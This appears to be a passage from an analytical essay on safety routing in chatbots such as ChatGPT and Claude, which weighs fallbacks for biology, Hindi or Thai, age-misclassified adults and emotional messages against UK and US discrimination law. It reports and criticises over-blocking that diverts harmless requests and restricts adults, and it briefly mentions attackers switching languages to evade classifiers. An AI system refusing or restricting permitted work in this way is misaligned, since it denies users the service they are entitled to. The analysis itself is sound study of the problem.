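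One answer is that a person in an acute crisis may be unable to judge, and the provider can't tell from a message whether the sender is competent or even an adult. Another is that Mill worried about coercion by the state and public opinion, whereas customers can go elsewhere if a company declines to offer one kind of conversation.

The second answer works only if customers know what they are getting. Someone who doesn't know that another model has taken over can't decide to leave, or to stay and trust the response less. Respect for autonomy therefore supports a clear notice even where the switch is justified.

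### The protective value of a cautious model

A fallback isn't always a loss, although the arguments so far depend on it being one. OpenAI found in tests that reasoning models follow its safety guidelines more consistently, so a suicidal user may be better off after being switched to one. A 15-year-old may also be better off without the sexual or violent role play that an adult account allows.

Too little blocking can also be unjust, because a scam written in a low-resource language mostly harms people who speak that language. A campaign that counted only needless fallbacks could leave those speakers less protected than before.

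But we learn little about how people feel or act afterwards by measuring whether the model follows guidelines. A user who finds the new tone cold may end the conversation. Instead of lowering the threshold, developers could protect neglected communities with a more accurate classifier, which could catch more harmful requests without diverting more harmless ones.

### Indirect discrimination in the UK

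In the UK, a rule can be unlawful even if it applies to everyone and nobody meant it to discriminate. The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* describe indirect discrimination as a policy that applies in the same way to everybody but particularly disadvantages people with a protected characteristic. Under section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010*, a claim has four elements:

1. The provider applies a provision, criterion or practice to people with and without the characteristic.
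2. It puts people with the characteristic at a particular disadvantage.
3. It puts the claimant at that disadvantage.
4. The provider can't show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

A provider's choice of threshold could easily count as a criterion or practice. The Act also covers services to the public, including those of private companies, and a chatbot that anyone can sign up for seems to qualify. It is less clear whether getting a different model within the same service is a particular disadvantage. A biologist would have had more trouble proving this disadvantage in August 2026 than in November, after Fable had become much better than Opus 5.

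The Act protects race, which includes nationality and ethnic or national origins, but it doesn't list language or profession. A Hindi speaker would have to argue that the router disadvantages people of Indian origin. Since 2024, people outside the protected group can also sue if the rule puts them at substantively the same disadvantage. That might help a white British aid worker who writes in Hindi. A virologist whose only complaint is losing Fable for virology has no claim of this kind.

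Age is a protected characteristic, but Sargeant and colleagues note that the protection doesn't cover under-18s as users of services. An adult could still argue that age prediction disadvantages young adults as a group, particularly if the selfie check most often fails people who have just turned 18. The provider could answer that protecting children is a legitimate aim, and the dispute would then be about proportionality. In the UK, even direct age discrimination is lawful if it is proportionate, but direct race discrimination can't be justified this way.

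### A UK analysis of uncertainty thresholds

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant and colleagues apply this law to systems that intervene when a model is uncertain. Their examples are a lender assessing credit risk and a judge considering the risk of reoffending. Under what they call selective abstention, the system withholds uncertain predictions, so the lender or judge decides those cases without them.

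They think an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to be direct discrimination. UK courts have generally required an almost exact match between a criterion and a protected characteristic, as between pregnancy and sex. A model's uncertainty depends on many things, such as the quality of its data, and is a property of the model rather than of the applicant.

That reasoning might not protect every safety classifier. An early version of HaloGuard treated non-Latin script as a sign of danger. Script is a feature of what the user wrote, and it is much more closely tied to ethnic origin than uncertainty is. If a court found direct race discrimination, the provider couldn't defend it as proportionate.

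Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that abstention treats two equally creditworthy applicants differently if the model has less data about one applicant's group. One gets a quick decision based on a prediction, while the other waits longer and depends more on the individual loan officer. The researchers consider this procedural difference enough to count as a disadvantage. The claim is stronger if the uncertainty comes from a calibration error that the lender could have corrected.

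The lender would then have to justify the threshold. Reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, but the lender would need evidence that sending uncertain cases to unaided people leads to fewer mistakes. It would also have to explain why it didn't recalibrate the model, set separate thresholds for different groups or use a milder intervention. It could argue that these alternatives would be too slow or would undermine its aim, but it would have to prove that.

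The milder intervention Sargeant and colleagues recommend is the yellow warning flag, which they call selective friction. Every applicant then goes through the same process, but a nervous or prejudiced loan officer who sees the flag may refuse a loan even when the model tentatively predicts that the applicant will repay. They cite research in which most human overrides were either no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. They suggest that officials record why they agree or disagree with a prediction.

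Some of this analysis carries over to safety routing. A router also creates two levels of service, and a provider that diverts Hindi speakers too often would have to explain why it hadn't retrained its classifier. The recommended remedy works less well for dangerous subjects than for emotional messages, where a provider could come closer to selective friction by leaving the user's chosen model in place and offering the more cautious one.

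Public bodies in the UK have a further duty to consider equality before they act. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. Nobody had to prove that the software was biased. By the same reasoning, a council or hospital that buys a chatbot for the public should ask the supplier how often it diverts harmless requests from different ethnic groups. Private companies have no equivalent duty to investigate.

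Data protection law adds less protection. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets people contest a decision and ask for human intervention only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and no person was meaningfully involved. An automated decision to report a user to the police might qualify, but a fallback to a more cautious model during an essay question is very unlikely to.

### Disparate impact in the US

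American lawyers call the same idea disparate impact, and the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate its use "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its rules under Title VI, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The Supreme Court had already ended private lawsuits under those rules in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

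Other agencies followed in 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* describes the consumer finance regulator's new credit rules, which took effect on 21 July. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported a similar change for schools that month. By October, the agency that enforces employment discrimination law was close to withdrawing its guidelines for employers, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

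The most relevant change for chatbots came on 7 August, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, announced that it would stop pursuing disparate-impact claims and wouldn't use its general power over "unfair or deceptive" practices against discrimination of any kind. That power still covers deception, so a subscriber who paid for one model and got another without being told might complain on that ground, whatever group they belonged to.

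*Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues that almost any policy affects some groups differently, so companies protect themselves from disparate-impact claims by making decisions based on race. It also objects that enforcers often guess people's race from their surnames and addresses. These criticisms are relevant to how a provider narrows a gap. A separate threshold for African American English would treat users differently by a trait closely linked to race, whereas the provider could add the dialect to the training data without classifying any user.

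Congress could restore federal enforcement, and some statutes still allow disparate impact claims. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes that Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, is one of them, and that no agency can repeal a statute. Workers might therefore have a claim if their employer judged them on output from a chatbot that kept diverting their requests, though Title VII wouldn't help a private subscriber.

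The Supreme Court may soon change how people prove intentional discrimination by public bodies. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that parents in Maryland say a race-neutral admissions policy was designed to disadvantage Asian American children. A court dismissed the case because those children made up at least as large a share of the pupils admitted as of the applicants. The justices will decide whether the parents must show disproportionate harm to prove intent. If not, a public school or agency that adjusted a neutral-looking router to help one racial group could face a challenge over its motives, even if the adjustment left no group with a higher fallback rate.

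### State law and the protected groups

The FTC's statement doesn't override state law, and New Jersey still recognises disparate impact. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. For services open to the public, a complainant must show that a policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The business must then show that the policy is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest". If it succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would achieve the same interest.

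In the UK, the provider has to justify its choice, including why it didn't use an alternative. In New Jersey, the complainant would have to show that a fairer classifier could work, which is difficult without access to the provider's systems. Both sides need empirical evidence, and stories about individual users aren't enough by themselves, so a claim could depend on the results of a matched-prompt test.

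The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025) applies the state's law to AI used by places of public accommodation. A ChatGPT or Claude user would first have to show that the chatbot is such a place.

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act explicitly covers primary language, citizenship and immigration status. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights at Business Establishments* (2025) explains that businesses may not provide "inferior service" because of these characteristics. The department's *Discrimination at Business Establishments* lists damages of at least $4,000 among the remedies.

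But an unequal effect usually isn't enough to establish liability in California. In a case about a website that was hard for a disabled customer to use, a state appeal court held that neither a policy's effects nor a failure to fix known effects proves intentional discrimination, according to BCLP's *California Court of Appeals Holds Ecommerce Only Website Not Subject to ADA*. So a provider that knows its router diverts Hindi speakers too often and does nothing would probably escape liability. If it deliberately set different thresholds for different languages, speakers of a language with a stricter threshold might have a better claim.

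Profession isn't on any of these lists. The nearest case involved a bankruptcy lawyer who sued Square, an online payment service, because its terms excluded bankruptcy lawyers, as LexBlog recounts. In *White v. Square, Inc*, the California Supreme Court held that he could sue without having signed up, but it didn't decide whether Square was allowed to exclude his profession.

| | UK Equality Act | New Jersey rules | California's Unruh Act |
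|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Not listed, but a claim may be possible through ethnic or national origin | Not listed, but a claim may be possible through national origin | Protected |
| Nationality | Protected as part of race | Protected | Citizenship and immigration status protected |
| Age | Protected, but not for under-18s using services | On the general list | Protected from age 40, according to the state's list |
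| Profession | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Liability for unintended effects | Yes, unless justified | Yes, unless justified | Generally no |

Under California's age limit, a 45-year-old whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor is in a protected age group, but a 19-year-old isn't, even though ChatGPT is more likely to make that mistake about the 19-year-old.

### Four cases compared

The moral and legal arguments both depend on the facts of each case. The language column below is based on tests of research classifiers, and the last column describes ChatGPT's router as it worked in autumn 2025.

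| Question | Biology fallbacks | Over-blocking in a low-resource language | Adults treated as minors | Emotional messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How grave is the harm averted? | Possibly mass death | Depends on the subject | Serious harm to a child | Possibly the user's own death |
| Does the group difference track real risk? | Partly, since the subject is dangerous but few users are | No evidence that it does | Often not, because missing information is enough | Only where the user is in real distress |
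| Is there a narrower means? | Clearer rules and vetting | Better training data | Restricting accounts only on positive signs of youth | Switching only for acute distress |
| Is the user told? | Yes, in Anthropic's apps | Depends on the provider | OpenAI explains the system and the age check publicly | Only if they ask |
| Is there a way out? | Vetting, mainly for professionals | Rewriting in another language | A selfie or identity document | Subscribers couldn't turn the router off |

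The biology fallbacks prevent the worst harm, and that harm would fall on other people, so a biologist can find little support in Mill's argument for objecting to them. The best objection is that vetting could separate many honest users from dangerous ones, but independent biologists still have no clear way to get vetted.

Over-blocking in Hindi or Thai is harder to defend. The gap seems to come from what the classifier hasn't learned, and in the UK a legal claim would be stronger if the error could be corrected. A provider might reasonably stay cautious about virology questions in Hindi while it retrains the classifier, since attackers could otherwise switch to Hindi. That risk doesn't justify diverting Hindi questions about the weather.

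When ChatGPT mistakes an adult for a teenager, the restriction protects no child. OpenAI calls its default "the safer route", and it is safer for the minors whom a narrower rule would miss. OpenAI's case for this trade-off depends on how many adults it restricts and how many of them can complete the age check, but it hasn't published those figures.

When the router acts on emotional messages, it restricts the same person it is meant to protect, so the autonomy objection is strongest here, except in an acute crisis. The main excuse for secrecy also doesn't apply. Anthropic worried that people would use notices to probe its limits on AI development, but a grieving user isn't trying to get around a classifier. A short, neutral notice would have little downside for OpenAI, though a badly worded one could make the user feel accused of being unstable.

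UK law may give some of these users another argument. A long-term mental illness can count as a disability, and a provider must not treat someone unfavourably because of something arising from a disability unless it can justify doing so. The claimant doesn't need statistics about a group. But the provider has a defence if it couldn't reasonably have known about the disability, and it could also argue that giving someone a more careful model isn't unfavourable treatment.

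The ways users can get back to the model they chose differ just as much. A virologist can ask an employer to vouch for their work, and a 30-year-old can show a passport to prove their age. No document proves that a question in Hindi is harmless, so a person who writes only in Hindi has to wait for the provider to improve its classifier.
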